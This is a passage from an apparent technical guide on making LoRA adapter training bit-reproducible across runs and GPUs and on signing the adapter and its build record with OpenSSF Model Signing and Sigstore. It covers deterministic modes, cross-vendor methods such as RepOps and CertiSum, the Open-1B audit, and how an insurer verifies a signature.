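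The dropout pattern depends on the seed and on how many random numbers the run has already drawn. If the supplier's script pauses every 100 steps to write a few sample letters and the rebuild skips this, later dropout patterns may differ. The rebuild should run the same script, including the step that writes samples. Training without dropout avoids this problem.

**Hash ordering.** By default, Python changes how it hashes text each time it starts, which can change the order in which it loops over a set of strings. If a script keeps the names of the adapted matrices in a set and writes them to the configuration file, their order can differ between launches. The model profile then fails a bit-for-bit comparison even when the weights match.

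When a run divides a batch among several GPUs, the order in which they add up their gradients depends on the number of GPUs and how they communicate. AMD advises keeping the number of GPUs and the way they share the work constant, and fixes the communication pattern to a ring. With two GPUs, the sum can't vary, because there is only one addition and a + b always equals b + a. The example uses a single GPU, which is the simplest solution for an adapter that fits on one.

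**Resuming from a checkpoint.** The checkpoint must save the full training state at its original precision. Restoring float32 weights from a bfloat16 copy is enough to make the final weights differ. Resuming also starts a new process, which repeats any timing tests that are still enabled. The supplier can check that resuming works by training once for 200 steps without stopping and once with a restart after step 100, then comparing the hashes of the final weights.

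### Why the settings still need a test

AMD found that a training run varied even with all the usual deterministic settings on. It trained a version of DeepSeek-V4 cut down to eight layers on its MI355X chips, with Primus's deterministic mode enabled. DeepSeek-V4 is a large open model, and the mode covers AMD's libraries and the communication between GPUs, but not the extra GPU routines written for this model. By comparing the losses from two runs, AMD found two routines whose backward passes varied, one of them an attention routine that used atomic additions.

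They fixed this by turning off all the model-specific routines, including several that had given identical results on repeated runs when tested one at a time, because nobody had tested them in combination. They also wrote a test that fails whenever a programmer adds another such routine without listing it. The resulting setup uses plain attention and fits only short sequences, so AMD recommends it for checking correctness, not for training.

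A supplier can find such problems by training the adapter twice, in separate processes on the same machine, and comparing the hashes of the weights. Full-length runs are safer than runs of a few steps because some routines, such as the embedding routine in the forum thread, give varying results only for certain tensor shapes. Comparing losses is a weaker test because two runs can print the same loss even when a few weights differ in their last bits.

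The test covers only the machine and software in the build record. Yang and colleagues point out that the GPU driver sometimes translates a routine into machine code itself when a program loads. A driver update alone could therefore change the result. Getting the same result on another GPU model requires special arithmetic libraries.

### What determinism costs

Deterministic routines are often slower, but how much slower depends on which operations a model uses. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, trained small networks to classify heart rhythms and medical images, and compared MD5 hashes of the trained weights from repeated runs on the same hardware. The hashes matched. (MD5 is an older hash for which people can construct two files with the same value, so it is fine for catching accidents but unsuitable for checking a supplier.)

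In one of the heart-rhythm networks, only a pooling operation used atomic additions in its backward pass. Replacing that backward pass with a loop that adds in a fixed order increased training time by about 1%. Shkolnikov compares this with an increase of 20 to 30% for PyTorch's global switch, a figure from another source that was not measured on these networks.

The comparison suggests that fixing one operation can add much less training time than slowing down all of them. But the network had only 1.65 million parameters, and the runs with matching hashes also had the global switch on, so they don't show that fixing that one operation would have been enough. For a language model, where the non-deterministic step is usually in attention, I expect a supplier would need the switch anyway.

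Better routines may reduce the slowdown from fixing the order of addition. Yang and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 20%. When they built a fixed order into the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU routines, 19 of their 27 test routines ran within 10% of the speed of the unrestricted versions, and a few ran faster.

Even the larger slowdowns add little time for the example adapter. Its training takes about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or roughly 45 minutes on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. A run that takes 30% longer needs about 13 more minutes.

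AMD recommends using deterministic mode for debugging and validation and turning it off for production runs. That is sensible for most training, but not for a supplier who promises a rebuild. A deterministic rebuild can't match an original whose training varied at random, so the run that produces the delivered adapter has to use deterministic mode too.

### Adapters trained by reinforcement learning

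The training examples discussed so far were fixed in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own. The supplier might have the model draft several letters for each claim, score them with a second model (the reward model), and adjust the adapter to make high-scoring letters more likely. If a rounding difference changes one word of a draft, the rest of the letter may change, along with its score and the resulting update to the adapter. A rebuild therefore has to reproduce the writing and scoring as well as the training.

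verl, an open-source library for this kind of training, has a mode for doing so. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, updated in June 2026, describe five layers, all of which have to be on:

1. In PyTorch, verl seeds the random number generators, turns on deterministic algorithms and turns off cuDNN's timing tests.
2. Before starting its worker processes, verl sets the environment variables they need, including Python's hash seed, and passes them on to every worker.
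3. vLLM, the program that generates the text, runs in a mode where the other requests in a batch don't affect a draft. Each request also gets a fixed seed.
4. Every request gets a fixed priority and an identifier based on it, in place of a random one. verl uses the identifier to choose between equally busy servers, so that the choice is the same in both runs.
5. The reward model scores one text at a time, because the part of vLLM that runs it supports neither priorities nor batch-independent results.

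Throughput typically falls by 10 to 30% without a reward model, and can fall considerably further with one that scores texts one by one. A supplier who can score letters with a simple program, for instance one that checks the claim number and the amount, avoids that further loss.

The first layer has a weak point because verl turns on PyTorch's switch with `warn_only=True`, so an operation with no deterministic version triggers a warning instead of an error. verl also sets a variable that requests deterministic FlashAttention, but if a model uses PyTorch's built-in attention, PyTorch's guidance implies that the backward pass can still vary. verl's example test compares the reward curves of two five-step runs, which might not reveal the variation. A supplier should also compare the hashes of the finished adapters.

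LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes another project, which joined SGLang, a text-generation program, to the training framework slime. Two independent runs on Qwen3-8B, a model about the size of the insurer's, produced identical curves. The developers used the stricter setting, `warn_only=False`, and fixed the cuBLAS workspace and the communication pattern as in the table above. They used version 2 of FlashAttention because its backward pass could be made deterministic. Deterministic text generation was 34.35% slower on average with the two faster attention libraries they tested. That figure covers only generation, so it isn't directly comparable with verl's.

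### Runs that use tools

verl's deterministic mode doesn't work when the model calls tools between turns, for example to look up a policy before finishing a letter. At present, these runs use random identifiers and skip the fixed priorities. Hu, Huang and colleagues add that fixing this wouldn't be enough, because a tool takes a different time to answer in each run, so the requests reach vLLM in a different order. They consider this inherent to such training.

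That may be slightly too pessimistic. The arrival order should matter much less if each draft's text didn't depend on the rest of its batch and its seed came from the claim rather than the server that handled it. verl bases the seed partly on the server. But even a perfect scheduler can't make the run repeatable if the tool gives a different answer the second time, as a search engine or a live database may.

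The supplier could instead save every draft, tool reply and score, and the probabilities that the training step needs, and treat them as data. A verifier could then repeat the updates exactly without generating any text. This would confirm that the saved drafts produce the signed adapter, but not that the model wrote them. A dishonest supplier could insert drafts of its own, so the verifier would need a separate check, such as taking a sample of the drafts and testing whether the model at that step would plausibly have written them.

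### Is irreproducibility overstated?

Mellinger and colleagues called non-reproducibility a myth in a January 2025 post from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute about buying and testing machine-learning systems. Hatta summarises their argument as saying that careful control of seeds and of parallel work inside the program turns the supposed randomness into a set of well-understood engineering problems.

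Much of the evidence supports them. Shkolnikov's hashes matched, and so did AOSSIE's on a single GPU. Hatta also cites Chen and colleagues, who reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly by recording the random numbers and replacing the non-deterministic operations. According to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek made the training of a large model, DeepSeek-V4, deterministic from end to end. Its engineers replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with their own and gave each of the GPU's processing units a separate buffer, so that the backward pass could add the buffers in a fixed order.

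But "well understood" seems too strong. AMD's engineers had to find the two faulty routines by experiment, and the forum user discovered the embedding problem only after upgrading. People can understand the causes once someone has found them, but they can't necessarily tell in advance whether a given script is free of them. Training with live tools is an even harder case because some of the variation comes from outside the computer.

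The Institute's view holds up well for an adapter like the insurer's, which was trained on fixed letters with one GPU. If a supplier says such training can't be repeated because machine learning is random, the insurer can reasonably ask which operation is responsible. Running the script with the global switch on and `warn_only=False` will often produce an error message that identifies the operation.

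## Getting identical weights on different hardware

Suppose the supplier trains the adapter twice on an H100 with every deterministic setting on, and gets the same hash both times. The insurer then runs the same script twice on its own A100, an older NVIDIA chip, with the same letters and seeds. Its two hashes match each other but differ from the supplier's. Neither company has made a mistake; the training is deterministic on each chip but not bitwise reproducible across the two.

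### Why two deterministic machines give different bits

Results differ across hardware mainly because of the order of addition, according to Yang and colleagues. A deterministic GPU always adds in the same order, but its matrix library picks an order that suits the chip. NVIDIA's library splits a sum differently depending on the chip's generation and the shapes of the matrices. In one multiplication on a GB300, it split sums of 576 products into three parts of 192 and added the subtotals at the end. Another chip may split them elsewhere, and a CPU may add all 576 from first to last.

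The circuits that do the adding also differ. Modern GPUs have matrix units (Tensor Cores on NVIDIA GPUs) that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic usually follows IEEE 754, a standard that defines how each operation rounds. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) points out that the matrix units don't comply with it, so results can change from one GPU generation to the next.

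*Hawkeye* describes one such change. A 16-by-16 Tensor Core operation adds 16 products to a running total. The A100's generation adds the first eight products to the total, then the other eight. The H100's generation adds all sixteen at once. Before each addition, both line the numbers up with the largest one and cut off any digits too small to fit. Suppose the total starts at zero, the first eight products include 2²⁰ and −2²⁰, the ninth is 2⁻²⁰, and the rest are zero. On the A100, the two large numbers cancel before the small one is added, so the answer is 2⁻²⁰, which is correct. On the H100, the small number is lined up with one about a trillion times larger and is cut off, so the answer is 0.

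It isn't always clear whether hardware or software causes a difference in results. *Hawkeye* also reports a test in which four products, 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001, summed to 0.0020 on an A100 and to 0 on an L40S. But the paper finds that the two chips' matrix units have the same structure, and its model of the A100 gives 0 if one instruction adds all four products. The difference may therefore come from the software routines that ran on the two chips.

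Chips can also differ in how they calculate a × b + c. A *fused multiply-add* rounds once, at the end, while separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Take 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02, rounding to three significant digits. The exact product is 1.0201, so the fused version gives 0.0001. The separate version first rounds the product to 1.02 and gives 0. Donaghy and colleagues explain that compilers make different choices for different chips. They also found that an ordinary processor divides a list of numbers by a whole number directly, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal. The results can differ in the last bit unless the divisor is a power of two. A difference could therefore arise when averaging over a letter's 1,311 tokens, but not when averaging over the example's four accumulation steps.

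*Subnormal numbers* are values so close to zero that a floating-point format can store them only with reduced precision. In float32, they lie below about 10⁻³⁸. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. AdamW squares every gradient, so a gradient of 10⁻²⁰ produces one. This difference probably wouldn't change a weight, because the optimizer adds 10⁻⁸ to the square root of its average of the squared gradients before dividing by the result. It would still change the hash of a checkpoint, because the checkpoint includes the optimizer's averages.

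Random numbers are a more obvious obstacle. The same seed gives different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, so the two runs would start with different values in matrix A, and dropout would switch off different inputs. The supplier can ship A's starting values, about 17 MB in float32, and train without dropout. Alternatively, both sides can use a *counter-based* generator, which calculates the number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result is the same whichever thread or chip calculates it.

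When training uses several GPUs, the communication software also sets the order in which they combine their gradients, and that order may depend on message size and how the machines are connected.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far two training runs can drift apart. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model of about the size in the example, on an AMD MI350X and an NVIDIA GB200, starting from the same weights and using the same text in the same order. Each run used its vendor's 4-bit matrix routines, and the losses differed from the first step. Over 200 steps, the median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest differences were 13.34% and 20.10%. Bfloat16 runs would probably stay closer together, since spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many output tokens with 4-bit numbers as with bfloat16.

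### Fixing the order everywhere

The most direct remedy is to rewrite every operation so that it adds and rounds the same way on all hardware. Gensyn's RepOps library does this. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as part of a procedure for settling disputes between companies that ran the same training job.

When RepOps multiplies two matrices, the GPU computes many entries of the result at once, because each entry is a separate sum. Within an entry, RepOps adds the products one by one, from first to last. This sacrifices little parallelism when the matrices are large enough to use the whole GPU. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and cosines.

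The current version handles the other causes by using the same conventions on all machines. It never fuses a multiplication with an addition, it uses a counter-based random number generator, and it sets subnormal numbers to zero because Apple's GPUs do.

RepOps needs no extra storage, but the supplier has to use it for the original run, so a verifier can't use it to reproduce an adapter trained with ordinary PyTorch. It also assumes that the hardware follows a common standard for each individual operation, which rules out the floating-point matrix units. The 2025 version supported only float32 jobs on a single GPU.

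Its slowdown depended heavily on the GPU. On an A100, training a Llama model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer than with PyTorch. On a T4, a much smaller GPU, it took 374% longer. Arun and colleagues also timed LoRA fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on an A100, which took 126% longer. These figures understate the slowdown for the insurer, because the PyTorch runs also used float32, while most suppliers train in bfloat16 on the matrix units, which is far faster.

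The open-source library *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) took this approach first. It controls the order of operations and uses correct rounding, which means that each basic operation returns the representable number nearest to the exact answer. With a fixed rule for ties, only one such number exists, so two machines that both round correctly must get the same result. But Rhyner and colleagues classify RepDL's reproducibility across hardware as partial or only argued for, and list no reported overhead. On the code's public page, Microsoft describes the project as being "for academic and non-production purposes". A supplier could study it, but probably shouldn't build a service on it yet.

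### Adding without rounding

The order of addition doesn't affect the result if no addition has to round. CertiSum, the newest method, uses this fact and works with a 4-bit number format called MXFP4. Each MXFP4 number is one of a few values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives) multiplied by a power of two that its block of 32 numbers shares. The product of two such numbers is therefore always a whole-number multiple of some small unit.

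Float32 can hold every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. If the absolute values of the products in a sum add up to less than that many units, and the units stay within float32's range, every subtotal fits and no order of addition can cause rounding. CertiSum checks this by multiplying the sum of the absolute values in one row by the largest absolute value in the other, which gives an upper limit without adding up the products. If that limit is too high, CertiSum tries tighter ones, and if those fail too, it recalculates the sum exactly by a slower method. On web text, 99.2% of the matrix results needed no more than float32's 24 bits.

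With CertiSum, the AMD and NVIDIA runs of Qwen3-8B-Base had identical losses at all 200 steps, on one GPU and on four. The hashes of the final weights and optimizer states also matched. At the larger batch sizes tested, training steps on AMD chips took 11.8 to 60.5% longer than with ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, but were still about as fast as with bfloat16 or somewhat faster. At smaller batch sizes, they took up to 77.3% longer than with ordinary 4-bit arithmetic.

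This is the best cross-vendor result so far, with much less overhead than RepOps. But the supplier in the example couldn't use it on an H100, which can't multiply MXFP4 numbers directly as newer NVIDIA chips can. The original run also has to use CertiSum, which covers only matrix products, attention and the combining of gradients. The remaining operations have to give the same bits on both machines by other means. The test run was also short, at 200 steps of one 4,096-token sequence, or about a fortieth of the tokens in the example adapter's training.

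### Recording the rounding decisions

In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh published a method for reproducing training exactly while letting each GPU add numbers in its own order. They used it to train ResNet-50, an image classifier, and GPT-2, an early language model, with identical results on three types of GPU.

The method described by Arun and colleagues does each calculation in float64 (about 16 significant digits) and then rounds the result to float32 (about seven). Two GPUs may differ in the last digits of the float64 result, but rounding nearly always removes the difference. The exceptions are results close to the halfway point between two float32 numbers. In rounding to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might get 2.4999999 and round down, while another gets 2.5000001 and rounds up. In such cases the trainer records which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds the same way.

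Training GPT-2 this way took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual. The log took up 18 MB per step, so 1,000 steps would produce 18 GB, which is larger than the insurer's base model. The log for the example adapter would probably be even larger, because its training run passes every letter through a much bigger model.

The method also works only if the hardware differences stay within the extra digits, which nothing guarantees. The log comes from the supplier, so the verifier should follow it only when its own result is close to halfway between two rounded values. Otherwise a dishonest supplier could log false rounding decisions to push the weights in a direction it chooses. *Hawkeye*, a later paper by Srivastava, Boneh and two others, mentions the storage as a drawback of the earlier approach.

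### Emulating the supplier's GPU

The newer method doesn't change the original training run, so the supplier can train at full speed with ordinary software. The verifier uses a program running on an ordinary processor to imitate the matrix units in the supplier's GPU, and only has to know which GPU the supplier used.

NVIDIA doesn't fully document how its matrix units round, so the developers tested them with small matrices chosen to reveal one property at a time: how the units group products, how many digits they keep, which direction they round, and how they treat subnormal numbers. The resulting program matched the hardware in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. It covers three NVIDIA generations and several number formats, including bfloat16.

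This method is slow. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, imitating an H100's bfloat16 multiplication of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 48 seconds. At that rate, the roughly 10¹⁸ operations in the example adapter's training would take about 11 years, and a single training step would take about four days. The developers argue that an auditor can accept a slow check because it happens only once. That is reasonable for one disputed multiplication, but not for rebuilding an adapter. They suggest that a GPU version would be faster, but they haven't built one.

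*Hawkeye* also leaves attention, whole models and other vendors' chips to future work. Even for plain matrix products, it reproduces only the arithmetic inside an instruction. The results of a training run also depend on how NVIDIA's closed-source library arranges thousands of instructions.

Yang and colleagues have worked out much of that arrangement. They put a large number, its negative and a tiny number into a row of zeros, moved the large pair along the row, and watched when the tiny number survived. In the multiplication with 576 products, it first survived when the pair reached position 192, which showed where the library had made its first cut. From such tests they wrote their own matrix routines and compared them with NVIDIA's on 110,813 random matrix shapes on a GB300. All matched except 60, where NVIDIA's library has a bug that drops the end of very long sums. (Anyone rebuilding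 a run that hit this bug would have to reproduce the bug as well.)

These routines matched the library on the GB300, GB200 and H100, but each comparison was made on a single chip, using that chip's own matrix units. To imitate a whole H100 training run on other hardware, someone would have to combine the routines with an emulator of the H100's matrix units, then do the same for attention, which Yang and colleagues describe only theoretically. That looks feasible, but nobody seems to have done it yet.

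### Open-1B

Gensyn has used RepOps for a full training run. In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, along with its data, checkpoints, training code and a program for auditing the run. They trained it on 400 billion tokens using six servers with eight H100s each. The run took 80,957 steps and 29.5 days.

After every step, the cluster hashed the batch, the gradients, the weights and the optimizer's state. It saved a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each starting from an earlier checkpoint. The cluster therefore repeated some steps, and the team could compare the hashes for those steps.

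An auditor with one GPU also needs to know which text the 48 GPUs processed at each step. Ordinary data loaders change the order of the text when the number of GPUs changes. Open-1B keeps the order fixed by defining one sequence of text windows, each 4,097 tokens long, before assigning any of them to a GPU. Three random generators with fixed seeds choose the source of the next document, the order of the files within each source, and the order of the documents within each file. With R GPUs, window m goes to GPU number m mod R, so changing the number of GPUs only changes which GPU reads each window.

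For most of the run, each GPU processed six groups of four windows per step. To replay such a step on one machine, the audit program takes over the work of the 48 GPUs in turn:

1. It loads the weights and the optimizer's state from before the step.
2. It processes the first GPU's six groups one after another and adds up their gradients, each multiplied by one sixth.
3. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in that server, adding each result to a running total in a fixed order, and averages the total.
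4. It repeats this for the other five servers and combines the six results as the cluster did: first with second, third with fourth, those two sums with each other, and finally the sum of the fifth and sixth.
5. It averages the result, updates the weights, and compares the hash of the new state with the published one.

The program combines servers' results as soon as it can, so it never has to hold all of them in memory. It also replaces every division in the averaging with multiplication by a reciprocal, to avoid the difference between CPUs and GPUs.

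Judging by the speed of one of Gensyn's servers, replaying a typical step on a single H100 would take about 15 minutes, and replaying the whole run would take nearly two and a half years, so the team divides the audit among volunteers. Full checkpoints exist only for every hundredth step, so someone checking step 4,567 presumably has to start from step 4,500. A complete 100-step segment would take about a day on an H100, and longer on a home computer.

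Such an audit covers only the segments that volunteers check, and a volunteer can report a match without doing the work. Several people should therefore check each segment, and somebody has to track which segments remain unchecked. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the Open-1B paper claims identical results for any number of devices but reports no replay on a different number of devices from the original run. The repeated steps after restarts show that the cluster could reproduce its own work, but not that a laptop could.

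### What Open-1B's reproducibility cost

The team compared RepOps with ordinary PyTorch on the same model and data. The table gives training speed in tokens per second, without hashing.

| Servers | PyTorch, bfloat16 | RepOps, bfloat16 | RepOps, int8 | Slowdown, bfloat16 | Slowdown, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 | 12.2× | 6.8× |
| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 | 11.4× | 6.5× |
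| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 | 10.1× | 5.8× |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 8.8× | 5.2× |

Int8 numbers are 8-bit whole numbers, and the GPU adds up their products as 32-bit whole numbers. These additions don't round, so their order doesn't affect the result and RepOps can use the fast matrix units. This is why Gensyn trained Open-1B in int8. Doing so reduced the model's quality somewhat, and by the end of training its loss had drifted about 0.2 from that of a bfloat16 version trained with PyTorch.

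The slowdown shrinks with more servers mainly because PyTorch loses time waiting for a slow network. The single-server figures are the relevant ones for an adapter trained on one GPU.

Hashing added about 6 seconds per step, which was 5% of the step time on one server and 21% on six, where each step is much shorter. The team expects to remove most of this overhead by hashing on the GPUs instead of first copying everything to the servers' main memory.

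### What an auditor of Open-1B has to trust

Donaghy and colleagues published the training code but describe RepOps as proprietary. The auditor's replay uses the same library as the original run, so a match doesn't rule out hidden code in RepOps. If such code altered certain weights at step 50,000, it would do so in both the training run and the replay, and the hashes would agree.

An auditor could replay a few steps in ordinary PyTorch and check that the resulting weights are close. This would expose a large alteration, but a small one could pass as a rounding difference. A second library, written independently to the same rules for order, rounding and random numbers, would provide a better check. The paper describes many of these rules, but the second library would have to follow all of them exactly to produce the same bits. Failing that, Gensyn could let outsiders inspect the source code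 and compile it themselves.

A rebuild on the supplier's type of GPU also relies on closed software, since NVIDIA doesn't publish the source of its matrix library. But NVIDIA has no obvious interest in one insurer's adapter, while Gensyn wrote RepOps and also trained Open-1B. If an unrelated supplier used RepOps to train the insurer's adapter, Gensyn's position would be closer to NVIDIA's. The insurer would still need permission to run RepOps, and a version that works on whatever hardware it has in five years.

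### Determinism at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's engineers made their training deterministic with far less overhead, but their problem was easier because they didn't need different types of chip to give the same result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives their goals as reproducible training and identical bits in pretraining, later training and text generation, which helps with debugging.

DeepSeek's routines fix the order of addition but still rely on the chip's matrix units, which round differently between chip designs. The results are therefore most likely bit-identical only on the type of hardware DeepSeek used. The paper describes the overhead as "minimal", and Yang and colleagues add that DeepSeek's matrix library reportedly matches or beats the standard approach in most major cases.

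In other systems too, most of the slowdown comes from making different types of GPU produce identical results, rather than from making results repeatable on one type. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% slowdown for deterministic training with NVIDIA's Megatron Core. For EasyScale, a system that keeps results the same when the number of GPUs changes, they list less than 1% on one type of GPU but 236% across different types, for image networks.

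### From pretraining to adapters

Much of Open-1B's design is easier to apply to an adapter. The build record already lists the order of the letters, training on a single GPU requires no gradient exchange, and one verifier can repeat the whole run. The training state is small, so hashing it after every step would take almost no compute.

The arithmetic doesn't get easier in the same way, because most of it happens in the base model. RepOps would therefore slow down nearly all of the work. If the twelvefold slowdown for bfloat16 also applied to the example, training would take about nine hours instead of 45 minutes, and the rebuild would take about another nine hours on an equally fast chip.

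Int8 might roughly halve that. But Open-1B used int8 from the start of its training, unlike an ordinary base model. Converting an ordinary model to int8 changes its outputs slightly, so the supplier would be training the adapter on a somewhat different model from the one the insurer identified by its hash. The supplier would have to declare the conversion in the build record, and either serve the converted model or test that the adapter still works well on the original. The same is true of CertiSum's 4-bit numbers.

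Nobody seems to have published a case of training a LoRA adapter for a model of this size on two makes of GPU and getting the same hash, either. Arun and colleagues timed such training with RepOps, which shows that the library can run it, but not that the weights match across GPUs. CertiSum's matching runs trained the whole model rather than an adapter. A supplier who promises a rebuild on any hardware should therefore demonstrate it first, on the full 1,000 steps and with the customer's type of chip.

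For most customers today, renting the same type of GPU as the supplier used is a better choice than reproducibility across hardware. Renting takes about an hour and works with ordinary software. Reproducibility across hardware is worthwhile if the adapter must remain checkable after that GPU is no longer on the market, or if several parties with different machines want to check it themselves.

The supplier has to make this choice before training, since RepOps, RepDL, CertiSum and rounding logs all have to be part of the original run. Of these methods, only emulation could still help with an adapter that already exists. It's too slow now, but that may change, and to allow for its later use the supplier only needs to keep an exact record of the GPU, the driver and the libraries.

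## Signing the adapter and its build record

Once two training runs have given the same weights, the supplier can sign the result. The signature should cover the build record as well as the model profile, so that nobody can later pair the adapter with a different record. For the insurer's adapter, the delivery might look like this:

```
claims-adapter/
    adapter_config.json          rank, alpha, adapted matrices
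    adapter_model.safetensors    the trained weights
    base_model.json              name, revision, SHA-256 of every file
    build_record.json            the record fixed before training
    serving.json                 version 1, chat template, precision
claims-adapter.sig               the signature
```

### From weights to signature

1. **Write the weights in a fixed layout.** A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each matrix's name, number format, shape and position, and the numbers follow. Two files can hold the same values but have different hashes because the matrices come in a different order or the header contains a different note. The supplier's script should fix all of this.
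2. **Remove whatever changes between runs.** Timestamps are the obvious case. A less obvious one is the base model's name in the configuration file. If the supplier loaded the base model from a folder on its own disk, PEFT records that folder's path, which will be different on the insurer's machine. The script should write the public name instead, sort the entries, and leave out the README.
3. **Hash every file.** It's better to hash the files themselves than a zip archive of them, because archives usually store modification times.
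4. **List the hashes in a manifest**, in a fixed order. The tool that Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote goes through a folder alphabetically by full path.
5. **Sign the manifest.**
6. **Publish the signature in a transparency log**, a public, append-only list in which anyone can detect later tampering.

A single command can carry out the last four steps. In tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues, signing added about half a second to the hashing time, and most of that half second was spent waiting for the log. The adapter is small and quick to hash, so the whole process takes little more than half a second.

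### Why the signature needs its own file

The insurer doesn't have the supplier's secret key, so it can't produce the supplier's signature. If the signature were inside the weights file, the rebuilt file would differ from the original even when all 6.8 million values matched.

Reproducible Builds' *Embedded signatures* describes three ways to check a rebuild against the original when software has to carry its signature inside. The verifier can copy the original signature into the rebuilt file, compare the two files with a tool that skips the signature, or strip the signature from the original before comparing. The last two depend on a tool that ignores some bytes, and someone has to make sure those bytes can't change what the program does.

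A detached signature avoids the problem because the insurer compares only the files in the folder. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), prefers detached signatures because embedded ones would require adapting every model format, and the number of formats keeps growing. With a detached signature, the supplier can also sign the same files again with a new key, or an auditor can add a second signature, without changing a byte of the adapter.

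### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The most widely supported format for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Its signature file has three layers. The innermost is the manifest, written as an *in-toto statement*. in-toto is a framework for signed claims about software, and each statement identifies a subject by its hash and contains a claim about it. The middle layer, a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), holds the statement and its signature. The outer layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate and proof of a log entry.

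The supplier can sign in several ways:

| Method | What the supplier must protect | What the insurer must know | Public log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore identity | A login or an automated workflow | The identity and who vouches for it | Yes |
| Certificate | A long-lived secret key | Which root certificate to trust | No |
| Plain key | A long-lived secret key | The public key | No |

The secret key for the second and third methods can stay on a security device, which the tool has supported since version 1.1.

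With Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, the supplier doesn't have to look after a key. The supplier's release manager logs in through Google, Microsoft or GitHub, or an automated workflow supplies proof of its identity. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and typically expires after 10 minutes. The supplier signs the manifest, sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's log, Rekor, and deletes the secret key. Rekor keeps its entries in a Merkle tree, like the one for the claims letters, and returns the hashes that connect the new entry to the root. The bundle includes these hashes so the insurer can check the entry offline.

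Anyone with a login can add entries to the log, so an entry doesn't show that a signature is legitimate. The log does let the supplier spot signatures in its name that it didn't make, but only if somebody there watches it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model as if the company had signed it.

A public log also shows outsiders when the supplier signs something and under which identity. If that is a problem, the supplier can use a private Sigstore instance. But if the supplier runs the private log alone, the insurer can't be sure the supplier hasn't rewritten it unless someone else keeps copies of the log's root.

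### What the insurer checks

With the `model-signing` tool and a Sigstore identity, signing and verifying take one command each:

```
model_signing sign claims-adapter --signature claims-adapter.sig

model_signing verify claims-adapter \
    --signature claims-adapter.sig \
    --identity releases@supplier.example \
    --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

The second command has to establish that:

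- the certificate comes from Sigstore's authority and contains the expected identity, confirmed by the expected provider;
- the signature fits the manifest, and the supplier made it before the certificate expired;
- the log contains the signature;
- every file in the folder has the hash in the manifest, with no files missing or added.

The insurer has to supply the expected identity. Josefsson complains in *Best practices for signature verifcation* (2026) that newer signing tools no longer address the problem of distributing public keys, which the older PGP system at least tries to solve. Sigstore replaces the key with an identity, but the insurer still has to learn the correct identity from a source other than the delivery. The contract is a good place to record it.

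The insurer should also test the tool by changing one byte of a copy of the adapter and confirming that the command rejects it. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0 of the command-line program could report that verification had passed when it had failed, and a script that relied on its exit code would have accepted the model. Version 1.0.1 fixed this, but the test could catch similar faults.

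CoSAI recommends verifying a model straight after download and again just before use. The same command also works on the insurer's rebuilt folder.

### Who signs models this way

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA instructs customers to check the signatures with a certificate that they also download from NGC. An attacker who controlled the catalogue could therefore replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful customer would keep a copy of the certificate from an earlier download or get its fingerprint another way. NVIDIA's example of a signed entry is Meta's Llama 3.1. Because customers check it with NVIDIA's certificate, the signature shows that NVIDIA published the files but doesn't show that Meta approved them.

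Mihai Maruseac, who leads the model signing project, said in a July episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the model site Kaggle signs models when users upload them with its library, then verifies the signatures on its servers. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and Cohere have also adopted the format.

Version 1.1.1 of the tool came out in October 2025, and in July 2026 Maruseac still described version 1.2 as coming soon. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labels the package alpha software, although the developers promised a stable interface from version 1.0.

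Nobody seems to have published a count of models with OMS signatures. The nearest figure is for Hugging Face's older system, in which publishers sign uploads with their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found these signatures on fewer than 2% of the site's models, so the insurer will probably have to ask for a signature. The supplier can sign an adapter without special support, because the tool treats a model as a folder of files.

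### Signed claims about the build

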